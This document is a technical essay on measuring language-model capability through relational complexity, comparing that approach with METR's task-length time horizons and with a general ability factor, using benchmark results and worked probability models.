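| 5 | 34.0% | 27% | 34.0% |
| 10 | 13.3% | 7.2% | 13.6% |
| 15 | 5.9% | 1.9% | 5.4% |
| 20 | 3.1% | 0.5% | 2.2% |
| 25 | 0.9% | 0.1% | 0.9% |

From five taxa upwards, a constant loss per taxon fits well. The scores predicted by the first version fall too fast, perhaps because some questions are easier than others. If a model identified each taxon 90% of the time in half the questions and 50% of the time in the rest, it would score 36% with four taxa and still get nearly 4% with 25, mostly from the easier questions.

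Neither version explains why accuracy more than doubles between two and four taxa, and a binding limit doesn't predict the rise either. Because of this rise, accuracy on this task doesn't show the monotonic decline that the paper's abstract describes. Accuracy probably rises because a motif is easier to notice when four of 50 sequences contain it than when only two do. Adding taxa also makes the list harder to complete, but this effect is weaker when there are few taxa.

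The trial in which GPT-5.2 answered each question five times can be used to test whether the errors are random slips. The developers counted the best of the five answers, and also built a combined answer from the taxa that appeared in most of them. This vote should remove most random slips. Single answers were right on 47% of the questions with four taxa, which implies an 83% chance of getting each taxon right. At that rate, a correct taxon will appear in at least three of five answers about 96% of the time, so the combined answer should be right on about 85% of the questions. It was right on 40%. With ten taxa, the same calculation predicts 77%, but the combined answer scored 7%.

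There were only 15 questions at each level, but the gap is far too large to be due to chance. GPT's errors must often recur from one attempt to the next, so random slips on individual taxa can't be the main cause. Errors could still accumulate over a list if certain taxa are hard to identify every time, or the model may repeatedly miss the motif in some questions altogether.

The developers' reading of the wrong answers also points to several causes. Gemini often found only part of the group. GPT tended to choose taxa with higher numbers even when the evidence didn't support them. Claude often identified relevant taxa early, then reversed its conclusion and answered that there was no significant homoplasy. This reversal loses the whole list at once, so it differs from failing to identify one taxon among many.

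### Telling a binding limit from accumulating errors

In their simplest forms, the two explanations predict different curves. If every extra taxon multiplies the score by the same factor, the scores form a straight line on a logarithmic scale. A firm limit would produce a high plateau up to the model's capacity and a sudden drop after it. REL's scores from five taxa upwards are close to such a line. But people's limit is soft, and if a model's limit also varied from question to question, its average score could decline smoothly too. A better test would change the items or the scoring.

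The easiest option is to count how many taxa a model finds instead of marking the whole list right or wrong. A model that identifies each taxon 77% of the time will find about three out of four and 19 out of 25. A model that can handle only four at once, and can't work through them in groups, will still find about four when there are 25. We can't tell which explanation fits Gemini's incomplete lists without counting the taxa in them.

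The test suggested earlier, which supplies the motif and asks about one taxon at a time, would also give success rates that an evaluator can multiply together. The product is the expected score on the full list if listing the taxa together adds no difficulty. If the model scores much lower, the gap measures the added difficulty of handling them together. The full-list question should also supply the motif, because otherwise part of the gap might come from having to find it.

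Items with a single short answer avoid the problem of long lists, but errors can still accumulate in the reasoning. In the earlier example of a lamp with four switches, a solver who knows the formula adds up four brightness values for a two-way interaction, eight for a three-way one and 16 for a four-way one. With 99% accuracy on each value, it would get 96% of the four-value sums right but only 85% of the 16-value sums. The evaluator should therefore include plain sums of four, eight and 16 values from the same table. If accuracy falls equally on both kinds of item, the extra steps are enough to explain the drop. If it falls further on the interactions, either the relation itself is harder or the model doesn't know the formula. Stating the formula in half the items would help to distinguish these two explanations.

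### The same RC in different domains

The models scored about 97% on A2, an algebra task with an RC of two. On two chemistry tasks that REL also assigns an RC of two, they averaged 65.7% (C1) and 38.1% (C2). C1 asks a yes-or-no question, so guessing would get half the answers right. Correcting for guessing lowers the C1 score to 31%, which would put the models' average capacity below two. The C2 score is harder to interpret because the task allows half marks.

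The developers' explanation, that C2 has higher operand complexity, is reasonable, but this means operand complexity has a larger effect than RC in their own comparison. Of the 39.7 points lost between C1 and C3, 27.6 are lost between C1 and C2, where RC doesn't change. The *Falsification logbook* makes the same point and also reports that when the prompt included a worked example, the order of difficulty was reversed for sets of fewer than 20 molecules, although the paper describes the order as unchanged.

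The number of molecules had little to do with failure on these two tasks. Average accuracy on C1 rose from 56% with five molecules to 71% with 50, perhaps because one odd formula stands out more in a larger set. C2 stayed near 39% for all sizes below 50. This supports the developers' decision not to count molecules as variables in C1 and C2, but it doesn't show that the two tasks are equally demanding, even though both have an RC of two.

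The models also rank differently in the two domains. GPT-5.2 had the highest average in algebra but the lowest score on all three main chemistry tasks, including 50% on C1, where Gemini scored 76% and Claude 71%. If one capacity determined success in both domains, the model with the highest capacity should do best in both, unless the models differ in how well they read molecules. Such a difference is quite plausible, but an evaluator would have to measure it before using an algebra score to predict performance in chemistry.

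Fesser told John that when tasks get slightly harder, a model "fails in a very predictable way". This is often true within a single REL task. To extend the claim across domains, an evaluator would need items in each domain at several levels of RC, with the same kinds of values, to see how far a model's score falls from its own starting point. REL's algebra tasks come closest to this, while its main chemistry tasks change the question along with the RC.

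### When accuracy falls without higher arity

Most other recent experiments on relational reasoning in language models vary the number of steps or the amount of material. *Relational Rank Geometry in Transformers* is an exception. It uses relations of three to six arguments, but it examined the models' internal states rather than how well they reason. The other experiments are still useful here because they show how scores fall as steps or material increase while arity stays the same.

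Evelo, Fowlie and Paperno (2026) varied depth, the number of relations in a question, in *Language Models Can Resolve Reference Compositionally, But It's Not Their Native Strength*. In their Personal Relation Task, models read a list of the friends, enemies, parents and children among six people, then answer a question such as "Who is Amber's parent's friend?" Every step is binary because each relation links one person to the next. Five models averaged 93.0% with two relations, 88.2% with three, 86.0% with four and 82.4% with five.

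A constant success rate of 96.2% per relation would give 92.5%, 89.0%, 85.6% and 82.4% for two, three, four and five relations, all within a percentage point of the actual averages. The pattern fits individual models less closely. GPT-4.1, for example, lost four points between two and three relations but only about one between three and five. Still, the averages show how accumulating errors can produce a steady decline with no change in relational complexity.

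The form of the question mattered more than its depth. Half the questions replaced names and relations with arbitrary letters, which lowered average accuracy from 95.1% to 79.7%. Half asked for a formula, such as friend(parent(amber)), instead of the person. Models scored 95.0% when asked for the formula and 79.8% when asked for the person, while the 32 human participants did better at finding the person. An evaluator who compared people and models in only one format could rank them wrongly.

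*RELIC* (Petty, Hu and colleagues, 2025) varied the size of the task. It gave eight models made-up grammars and asked whether a grammar could produce a given string of symbols. A rule in such a grammar might allow the symbol S to become A followed by B. Applying the rule relates three symbols, so the step is ternary however many rules the grammar has. The 200 grammars had up to 500 rules of this kind, and the strings had up to 50 symbols. The best model, o3, was right 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and all the models fell to about chance on the largest grammars.

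Their analysis suggests a third reason for a falling curve. On short strings, models in the GPT-4.1 family often tried to derive the string from the rules. On longer strings, they switched to irrelevant clues, such as length. The correct method needs more reasoning for longer strings, but the models' output peaked at around 10% of the allowed length and then declined. Petty and colleagues found the same decline in o3 and o4-mini, whose reasoning they couldn't read. A model that has stopped trying the right method may look as if it has reached a capacity limit. Recording how much it writes on each item would help detect this.

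In *Assessing the Relational Abilities of Large Language Models and Large Reasoning Models*, Raemaekers, Finn and De Houwer (2025) varied the number of premises in a problem from one to five. Their 13,640 problems used nonsense words, as in "COR is the same as WUG and WUG is different from LOM". They regard problems with more premises as more relationally complex. Under the peak-step rule, extra premises mostly add steps rather than complexity, because a solver can combine two premises and carry the result forward.

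All four models stayed close to perfect on "more than" and "before", regardless of the number of premises. On "same" and "opposite", the two GPT-OSS models lost about ten points as the number of premises increased, and the two Llama models fell to chance. If the number of premises alone determined difficulty, scores should have declined similarly for all the relations.

The logic of the problems may explain the difference. In a chain of comparisons with a definite answer, every premise points in the same direction, so a solver can often answer from just one. In a chain that includes opposites, the answer depends on whether the number of opposites is odd or even, so a single error reverses it. If a model misread each relation 10% of the time, its accuracy would fall from 90% with one premise to 66% with five, even though a second error can cancel the first.

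The analogy problems come closer to changing the arity, because the model must judge whether the relation between A and B is the same as the one between B and C. The GPT-OSS models scored about 83% on them, and the Llama models about 50%. But the wording is ambiguous, and Raemaekers and colleagues accept that if A is five more than B and B is twenty more than C, a model could defensibly call those relations different.

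In *R-ConstraintBench*, Jain and Wetter (2025) asked models to schedule tasks under up to 200 ordering constraints, each requiring one task to finish before another starts. Further versions added deadlines, periods when equipment is unavailable and pairs of tasks that can't overlap. Another set framed the same kinds of constraint as a plan for moving a data centre. A model's breakpoint is the first level at which it solves fewer than seven of ten problems.

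| Model | Ordering only (five stages) | Mixed constraints | Data centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Above 200 | Above 200 | 95 |
| o3 | Above 200 | Above 200 | 49 |
| Grok 4 | Above 200 | 40 | 61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 199 | 50 | 50 |

Jain and Wetter conclude that models fail because constraints interact, not because the chains of tasks are deep. The results for Grok and Gemini fit this, but GPT-5 and o3 never dropped below 70% on the mixed constraints. In o3's invalid schedules, 94% of the violations were of ordering constraints, which link only two tasks each. The study varies the number and kind of constraints but doesn't control how many tasks each one links. A machine that can handle three jobs at once creates a relation among four or more competing jobs, so varying only the machine's capacity would test arity more directly.

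The breakpoint is an unreliable measure of capacity. A model with a steady success rate of 85% has a 5% chance of solving six or fewer of any ten problems. Over 200 levels, it would dip below the threshold about ten times by chance, and the first dip would come at around level 20 on average. An evaluator would do better to fit a curve to the results from all levels and report the range of capacities that fit them about equally well.

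## Comparing relational complexity with task length

A capacity estimate is the level of relational complexity at which a model starts to fail, and a time horizon is the task length, measured in human working time, at which it starts to fail. The two measures can give conflicting results because a long task may consist entirely of easy steps, while a short task may contain one very hard step.

### How METR measures a time horizon

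The task-length measure comes from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced it because benchmark scores give little indication of what a model can do in practice.

To estimate how long a task takes, METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to attempt it, then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. (Times of one hour and four hours have a geometric mean of two hours.) Most of the tasks are in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check the answers. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) counts 228 tasks, typically with about four human attempts each. For 29% of them, METR had no valid human time, often because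 too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's estimate.

Each model then attempts each task about six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = α − β log₂ *t*

Here *p* is the probability that the model succeeds on a task that takes a human *t* minutes, and α and β are numbers chosen to fit that model's results. At 50% success the left side is zero, so log₂ *t* = α/β. If α were 4 and β were 0.5, the horizon would be 2⁸ = 256 minutes, or a little over four hours. On the same curve, the model would have a 73% chance of succeeding on a 64-minute task and a 27% chance on a 17-hour task.

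Kwa and colleagues estimated a horizon of about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 and found that the best models' horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Growth has since sped up. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months. The best public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

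These capabilities "are getting harder to measure", according to the full title of that METR report, partly because the best models now fail few of the older tasks. METR calls any measurement above 16 hours on that older set unreliable. With so few failures to fit, small decisions affect the estimates. In January, METR (2026) enlarged the task set, which raised GPT-5's horizon by 55% and cut that of one version of GPT-4 by 57%. In March, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

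The human times are uncertain too. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that a systematic error in these times as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. But no variation of the analysis changed the doubling time by more than 10%, so the growth rate is much better established than the length of the horizons in hours.

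The other difficulty is that programs can't check some of the work people most want to forecast. METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, which its staff judged. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the staff found none of the designs useful. METR still rates the newest models "borderline above the bar" on such tasks, while models from a year earlier were clearly below it.

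### A constant chance of failure

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple explanation for why success falls with length in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). A task is a series of steps, and a mistake at any of them can end the attempt. If the risk is the same for every minute of human working time, success declines like the amount of a radioactive isotope:

*P*(*t*) = 2^(−*t*/*h*)

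where *h* is the 50% horizon. The model succeeds on a quarter of tasks twice as long as its horizon and an eighth of those three times as long. Its 80% horizon is *h* × log₂(1/0.8), or about 0.32*h*. With a 50% horizon of 27 hours, the 80% horizon would be 8.7 hours and the 99% horizon only 23 minutes.

Ord later changed his mind. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, credits a new analysis by Gus Hamilton, who added a second number, κ, to the formula:

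*P*(*t*) = 2^(−(*t*/*h*)^κ)

The risk is constant if κ is 1. If κ is below 1, the risk falls as the task goes on, so the model does better than Ord first predicted on tasks longer than its horizon and worse on shorter ones. *The Half-Life Tax*, an online model of what AI agents cost, gives Hamilton's estimates of κ as about 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models and 0.37 for people. The table shows what these values imply.

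| κ | 80% horizon as a share of the 50% horizon | Success at ten times the 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (constant risk) | 32% | 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 28% | 0.4% |
| 0.6 | 15% | 6% |
| 0.37 (people) | 5% | 20% |

If tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, the long tasks that a model completes will mostly be the easy ones. Average success will then fall more slowly with task length than constant risk predicts, even if the risk within each task never changes. This is a simpler explanation for an apparent fall in risk than a change in the agent itself. The agent might also become less likely to fail once it is well into a task, perhaps because it has understood the problem, but the data record only whether it completed each task.

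Repeated runs support the second explanation. METR's method page gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. If each run had been a coin toss, six runs of the same task would have agreed only 3% of the time. Across all the models, Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of sets of runs were unanimous. The standard fit predicts about 60%, because it assumes that the time a person needs for a task determines the model's odds of success and that runs are independent.

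Most of a model's failures come from particular tasks that it fails repeatedly, much as GPT-5.2 repeated its errors on REL's evolutionary trees. Task length doesn't identify these tasks. Relational complexity might, but missing knowledge or a broken task could also explain the failures.

### Length and complexity in the Tower of Hanoi

The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs, A, B and C, and a stack of discs on peg A with the largest at the bottom. The player must move the stack to peg C, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With *n* discs, this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

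Halford and colleagues analysed the planning behind the first move in the Tower of Hanoi. With two discs, the player must move disc 1 to peg B before moving disc 2 to peg C. This plan has four roles: the two discs and their destinations. With three discs, disc 3 can't go to C until disc 2 is on B, and disc 2 can't go to B until disc 1 is on C, which makes six roles. Each further disc adds two roles.

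| Discs | Moves | Roles in the first plan | Roles after chunking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 7 | 6 | 4 |
| 4 | 15 | 8 | 4 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 20 | 4 |

The last column is for a player who treats all the discs above the largest one as a single object, which psychologists call a pyramid. This player plans to move the pyramid to B so that the largest disc can go to C. Moving the pyramid is the same puzzle with one disc fewer, so the player can use the same plan again. Halford and colleagues conclude that nobody needs to process more than a quaternary relation at any point.

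An even easier method is to move the smallest disc on every other turn, always one peg along in the same direction. On the turns in between, the player makes the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disc. Someone who knows this rule and which direction to use can solve ten discs without planning, though it takes more than a thousand moves.

Adding discs therefore makes the puzzle longer for every player, but it raises the relational complexity only for a player who has to plan without chunking. If a model fails at ten discs, an evaluator can't tell from the number of discs whether the plan was too complex or the model made a mistake while carrying it out.

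### The dispute over Apple's puzzles

This ambiguity was central to an argument in 2025. *The Illusion of Thinking*, a study by Apple researchers, tested models on the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles that can be made larger. Models that reasoned in writing did better than ordinary ones on medium-sized puzzles, but both kinds failed completely on large ones, however much computation they used. The reasoning models also wrote less reasoning once a puzzle was too hard for them.

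In River Crossing, another of the puzzles, several actor-agent pairs must cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five discs, which takes 31 moves, but it failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11. If length determined difficulty, the model should have done better at River Crossing.

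Relational complexity is a plausible explanation. To choose who crosses next, a solver has to consider who will be left on the near bank, who will be together on the far bank, and who can bring the boat back. A change that fixes one bank can break the rule on the other. The Apple researchers suggested instead that models had probably seen few examples of River Crossing in training, whereas the Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise. Because the puzzles differ in both RC and likely familiarity, the comparison is only weak evidence for RC, though it is good evidence that length is not the sole cause of difficulty.

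*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) objects that the original study confused the length of a solution with the difficulty of finding it, since each move in the Tower of Hanoi is trivial to decide. When the models could write a program to print the moves instead of listing all 32,767 themselves, they solved 15 discs with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens. This shows that the models knew a method for large puzzles, though they may have recalled a program they had seen many times. It doesn't show that they could carry out the method thousands of times without a mistake.

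The reply also points out that some of Apple's River Crossing puzzles had no solution. Six or more pairs can't cross under the rules in a boat that holds three people, so a model's failure on those puzzles is not evidence of a limit on its ability.

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) repeated both tests. In the Tower of Hanoi, models still struggled at around eight discs (255 moves) even when they could work in smaller stages, so the length of the answer wasn't the only problem. In River Crossing, models solved puzzles with more than 100 pairs once the test included only solvable ones.

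That second result makes sense in terms of RC. Puzzles of this size need a boat for at least four, which allows a simple routine: two pairs cross, one pair brings the boat back, and the next pair gets in. Partners always travel together, so nobody breaks the rule. A hundred pairs take 197 crossings, but their puzzle is simpler than the three-pair puzzle with a boat for two, because the solver needs to remember only the routine. The three-pair puzzle takes 11 crossings but has no such routine, and at one point a pair has to come back across the river, away from the goal.

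All these results come from models released by mid-2025, so they are better evidence of what makes a puzzle hard than of what current models can solve.

### A model with both length and complexity

Ord's explanation and relational complexity fit together if the risk at each step depends on its arity. Let *r*(*a*) be the probability that a model gets a step of arity *a* right. If every step has to be right, the probability of completing the task is the product of these reliabilities:

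*P* = *r*(*a*₁) × *r*(*a*₂) × … × *r*(*aₙ*)

Suppose a model gets binary steps right 99.9% of the time and six-way steps right only 10% of the time. It will complete a task of 100 binary steps with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%. A task with nine binary steps and one six-way step is a tenth as long, but the model will complete it less than 10% of the time. The six-way step lowers the chance of success as much as about 2,300 binary steps would.

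The next table adds a four-way step with a reliability of 90%. All three values are illustrative, and each task has at most one step that isn't binary.

| Steps in the task | All binary | One four-way step | One six-way step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | 89% | 10% |
| 100 | 90% | 82% | 9% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 33% | 4% |

Ord's constant risk is the special case in which every hour of work contains the same mixture of steps. If some tasks contain a hard step and others of the same length don't, success varies from task to task, as it does in the repeated runs, and the average success rate falls more slowly with task length than constant risk predicts.

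The model also shows that RC leaves out the number of steps. A task's RC is the arity of its peak step, so all three tasks in the first column would have the same RC, even though success falls from 99% to 37%. A task with one six-way step would also have the same RC as a task with ten such steps. To predict success on long tasks, an evaluator needs to know how many steps there are at each arity.

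The formula assumes that one mistake fails the whole task, which is too strict for an agent that can check its work. If a model can recognise a correct answer to the six-way step, and each attempt is independent, 20 attempts raise its chance of getting past that step from 10% to 88%. Kwa and colleagues attribute much of the growth in time horizons to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes, both of which matter more as the number of steps grows. Retries help less when a model makes the same mistake every time, and hardly at all when it can't tell a right answer from a wrong one. This may partly explain why models have progressed further on tasks with checkable answers than on tasks that require judgement.

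### Messy tasks and real work

METR's tasks come with clear instructions and a definite test of success, whereas most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score. METR found that AI agents did worse on the messier tasks in its original set. They also did substantially worse when METR judged the work as a whole instead of running an automatic test.

Some kinds of mess probably raise relational complexity. For example, a change to a program may have to pass its tests, fit the rest of the code and be easy for others to maintain, and improving one of these can make another worse. Other kinds, such as missing information, make a task harder without adding interacting variables, so relational complexity would explain only part of the effect of mess.

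Companies now publish figures on how their models perform in everyday work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, cites OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which found that the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs models.

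*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared such figures with horizons that forecasters had extrapolated from METR's data. For the best models of September 2026, the extrapolated 80% horizon was 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's own figure, which must have been about 12 minutes. Forecasters extrapolated the 26.7 hours from a general index of benchmark scores, so the gap isn't an error in METR's measurements. Employees may also give agents tasks that nobody could complete, which would lower OpenAI's figure.

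OpenAI's numbers also fit badly with a constant risk of failure. Under that assumption, an 80% horizon of 12 minutes would imply a 50% horizon of 37 minutes and a success rate of about 4% on three-hour tasks, but the reported rate for tasks of two to four hours is 46%. The 12-minute horizon and the 46% rate may not describe exactly the same models, but the difference is so large that the tasks must vary greatly in difficulty for reasons other than length.

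### Cost, realism, forecasting and explanation

Measuring time horizons takes a lot of time, and longer horizons take more. Four human attempts at a 27-hour task take 108 hours of skilled work, and testing one more model on METR's existing tasks usually takes one or two weeks. By contrast, a program can generate thousands of puzzles at a chosen level of relational complexity. Scoring the relational complexity of real work is slower, because an analyst has to find out how people do each task, as in the studies of air traffic control.

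Time-horizon tasks are clearly more realistic than RC items. They resemble parts of a real job, even if they are too tidy, while most RC items are short puzzles. METR also excludes long tasks that are really many short ones. It would treat 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because many people could share the work. This rule removes some long tasks of low complexity, such as counting peas, but not all of them. For example, people can't share the work of a treasure hunt in which each clue gives only the location of the next, even though each step involves only a binary relation.

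The time horizon also has a forecasting record, which RC lacks. Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, a critical article, reports that one group of forecasters called METR's suite "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". So far, the forecasts have been too low. A horizon of one hour in March 2025, doubling every seven months, would have reached about seven hours by November 2026, but METR measured horizons of up to 27 hours, partly on new tasks. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, a METR researcher describes software forecasts made in January 2026 that already seemed much too conservative a month later. Evaluators could begin a similar record for RC quite cheaply by running every older model still available on the same set of items.

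RC explains failure better than human time does. Human time depends on how much work a task involves, how much the person has to look up and how complex each step is. It partly reflects RC, since participants in the 2005 experiment slowed down as the number of variables rose. But it can understate the difficulty of a short task that most people fail, because METR averages only the successful times. If one person in four solves a puzzle, and does so in ten minutes, it counts as a ten-minute task. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failed human attempts raises models' horizons by 28–47%.

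Difficulty also doesn't rise steadily with task length. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard each of METR's tasks is for models from the models' successes and failures, and found that tasks taking a person between two and 30 minutes are almost equally hard on average. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. They warn that difficulty could also level off or rise sharply over some ranges of longer tasks. METR's researchers have also found that the time a person takes predicts models' success poorly on questions about videos.

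### An experiment that crosses length with complexity

Existing data could provide a first test. Nguyen and Fithian describe a general procedure that estimates each task's difficulty from the models' results, fits a curve relating difficulty to an outside measure such as human time, and uses the curve to express each model's ability in that measure's units. Someone with access to METR's tasks could score each one by its peak step and see whether RC predicts difficulty among the tasks of two to 30 minutes, where human time hardly predicts it. The scorers would have to work without seeing the models' results, because people who know a task is hard can easily find a complex step in it.

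This test can't separate RC from everything else that varies among real tasks, so a designed experiment is also needed. Each item could be a chain of simple lookups with one question about the lamp and its four switches partway through. The answer would determine the next lookup, so the model couldn't skip the question. The experimenter would independently vary the number of steps (10, 100 or 1,000) and the arity of the lamp question (three, four or five). Every item would contain the same tables and the same amount of text, with irrelevant lookups to fill out the shorter chains.

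Each item would also have a second version that states the answer to the lamp question, so that the model only has to do the lookups. Dividing the success rate on the full items by the rate on the second versions, with a correction for lucky guesses, gives the reliability of the hard step. If the two-part model is right, this reliability will depend on arity but not on chain length. If it falls in longer chains, length makes complex steps harder as well as more numerous, and multiplying separate reliabilities will overestimate success.

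Nine combinations with 100 different items each would give a standard error of at most five percentage points per combination. Running the same item many times would add much less information than writing new ones, since repeated runs usually give the same result.

The experimenter should also time skilled people on the items, letting them take notes if the model can, and then predict the model's results on a fresh set of items from human time alone, from the number of steps and the arity, and from all three measures together. If human time alone predicts the results as well as the other two combinations, there is little reason to score relational complexity. The most informative items are short chains with a five-way question and long chains with a three-way question. Human time should rank the long chains as harder, while the two-part model predicts that an AI model with low capacity and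 reliable lookups will fail the short ones.

In a second version, the experimenter could plant bugs in programs of different lengths. Each bug would appear only when two, three or four settings had particular values. The experimenter would limit the model's test runs, because with six on–off settings it could otherwise try all 64 combinations.

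## Comparing relational complexity with a general ability factor

General ability, like human working time, is an alternative to relational complexity (RC) for predicting what a model can do. If the models that cope best with four interacting variables are also the best at everything else, an evaluator could use the models' average benchmark scores instead of the puzzles. The general factor, *g*, is calculated from the correlations between tests.

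### From a table of correlations to a factor

*Genetic Basis of a Cognitive Complexity Metric*, a twin study that Halford co-authored, gave 787 participants (twins and their siblings, with an average age of 17) three tasks designed to measure relational processing. They answered questions about who did what in complicated sentences, put letters in order from clues, and worked out which symbol belonged in a cell of a Latin square. People who did well on one task tended to do well on the other two.

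| | Sentences | Ordering | Latin squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sentences** | 1 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| **Ordering** | 0.56 | 1 | 0.47 |
| **Latin squares** | 0.40 | 0.47 | 1 |

Factor analysis accounts for a table like this by assuming that each score has two parts:

*z* = λ*g* + *e*

Here *z* is a person's score on one test, in standard deviations above or below the average, and *g* is the person's position on the common factor. The loading λ measures how strongly the test depends on that factor. The remainder *e* covers everything that affects this test alone, including luck. If the remainders of different tests are unrelated, two tests can correlate only through *g*, and their correlation is the product of their loadings.

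The loadings can therefore be calculated from the correlations. For the sentence task, λ² = 0.56 × 0.40 / 0.47 = 0.48, so the loading is 0.69. The same method gives 0.81 for ordering and 0.58 for Latin squares. As a check, 0.69 × 0.81 = 0.56, the correlation between the sentence and ordering tasks. A squared loading is the share of a task's variance that the factor explains, which averages 49% across the three tasks.

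Many researchers instead report the first principal component, the weighted sum of the scores that captures the most variance. It also includes some of the remainders, so its share of the variance is larger, 63.9% for these three tasks. Even with five unrelated tests, the first component would have 20% of the variance, so a percentage is hard to interpret without knowing the method and the number of tests.

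Three loadings can match almost any three positive correlations, so this example doesn't test whether one factor is enough. Twelve tests have 66 correlations but only 12 loadings, so a single factor can easily fail to fit.

### A factor depends on who takes the tests

Suppose an algebra test and a grammar test both consist of ternary items. Four older models score 20% or 30% on each test, with one model for each of the four combinations. Four newer models score 80% or 90% on each test, again with one model for each combination.

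| Models in the analysis | Correlation between the tests | RC of the items |
|---|---|---|
| Four older models | 0 | 3 |
| Four newer models | 0 | 3 |
| All eight models | 0.97 | 3 |

Within each group, a model's algebra score does not predict its grammar score, so there is no common factor. Pooling the groups produces an almost perfect common factor because the newer models are better at both tests. Pooling changes neither the models' scores nor the relations in the items.

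Something similar happens with people. The twins' combined score on the three RC tasks correlated 0.65 with IQ, but their IQ scores had a standard deviation of 12.3, smaller than the usual 15. After the standard correction for this narrower range, the estimated correlation is about 0.72.

In the reverse case, all the test takers are equally able. The group would have no *g*, because *g* describes differences between people, but RC could still affect their scores. In Du and Sun's experiment, for example, accuracy on Latin squares could have fallen just as steeply from binary to quaternary puzzles even if all the students had been equally able.

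Birney and Beckmann (2022), in *Intelligence IS Cognitive Flexibility*, warn against reading a factor as a process inside a person. Comparisons between people show which abilities vary together across a group, but those abilities may be organised differently in each person. Birney and Beckmann argue that researchers need to study how one person's performance changes with the demands of a task. An RC experiment does this when it gives the same person items at several levels of complexity. A capacity estimate therefore makes sense for a single model, whereas calculating a *g* score requires other models for comparison.

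### Relational complexity and intelligence in people

The twins' combined RC score also correlated 0.61 with reasoning and 0.48 with working memory. Retesting some participants showed how much the scores vary between occasions, and correcting for this raises the correlation with IQ from 0.65 to about 0.79.

The researchers suggest that a limit on relational processing restricts reasoning and working memory, and through them IQ. Their evidence is partly genetic. Relational complexity (RC) scores correlated 0.67 between identical twins and 0.37 between non-identical twins and siblings, and in the best-fitting model, genes accounted for 67% of the variation. Genetic influences on RC also accounted for 72% of the genetic overlap between reasoning and working memory. This fits their explanation, but the same pattern could arise if the genes affected a more general ability that all the tests depend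 on.

Some of the correlations fit less well. If the three tasks share a capacity of their own, they should correlate more with one another than with IQ, but they correlated 0.40 to 0.56 with one another and 0.47 to 0.56 with IQ. The comparison slightly favours IQ because it combines five subtests and is therefore more reliable than a single task. Even so, the correlations give no sign of a separate RC factor.

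Scores on the Latin square task also correlated only 0.27 with working memory, although RC theory connects both to a limit of about four items. The task's low reliability partly explains this weak correlation. When 20 pairs of twins repeated the task, their first and second scores correlated 0.44. Correcting for unreliability raises the correlation with working memory to about 0.48, but this figure is very uncertain because so few people were retested.

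The published correlations are enough to check whether RC adds anything to IQ. If two predictors correlate *r*₁ and *r*₂ with an outcome and *r*₁₂ with each other, the share of variance they explain together is

*R*² = (*r*₁² + *r*₂² − 2*r*₁*r*₂*r*₁₂) / (1 − *r*₁₂²).

IQ alone explains 24% of the variance in working memory, and IQ with RC explains 29%. The sample had more than 750 people, so this gain is unlikely to be due to chance. But any three extra tests might have helped by measuring general ability more fully. Ruling this out would require a second set of tests that is just as long and reliable but low in RC.

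Another limitation of the RC score is that it reflects overall accuracy on the tasks, so a person who reads the sentences carelessly gets a lower score even if their accuracy doesn't fall any faster than other people's as RC rises.

### The general factor in language models

In 2023, Burnell and colleagues analysed 29 language models on 27 tasks and found three factors: reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) explains that the language-modelling factor loaded on tasks such as completing sentences from large collections of text.

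In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2023) found a single dominant factor in language models' test scores. They started with 3,862 models, removed near-duplicates to leave 591, and chose 12 tests covering mathematics, reading, common sense and specialist knowledge. The average correlation between tests was 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 in people. They expected four narrower factors beneath the general one but found only one narrower factor, which combined knowledge with reading.

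The length and content of the tests may help explain why models have a stronger general factor than people. Models don't get tired, so they can take tests with thousands of questions, which makes the scores very reliable. The tests were also less varied than a full battery of human tests and included no spatial tasks. The average correlation among the six shortest tests was 0.63, so test length explains only part of the difference.

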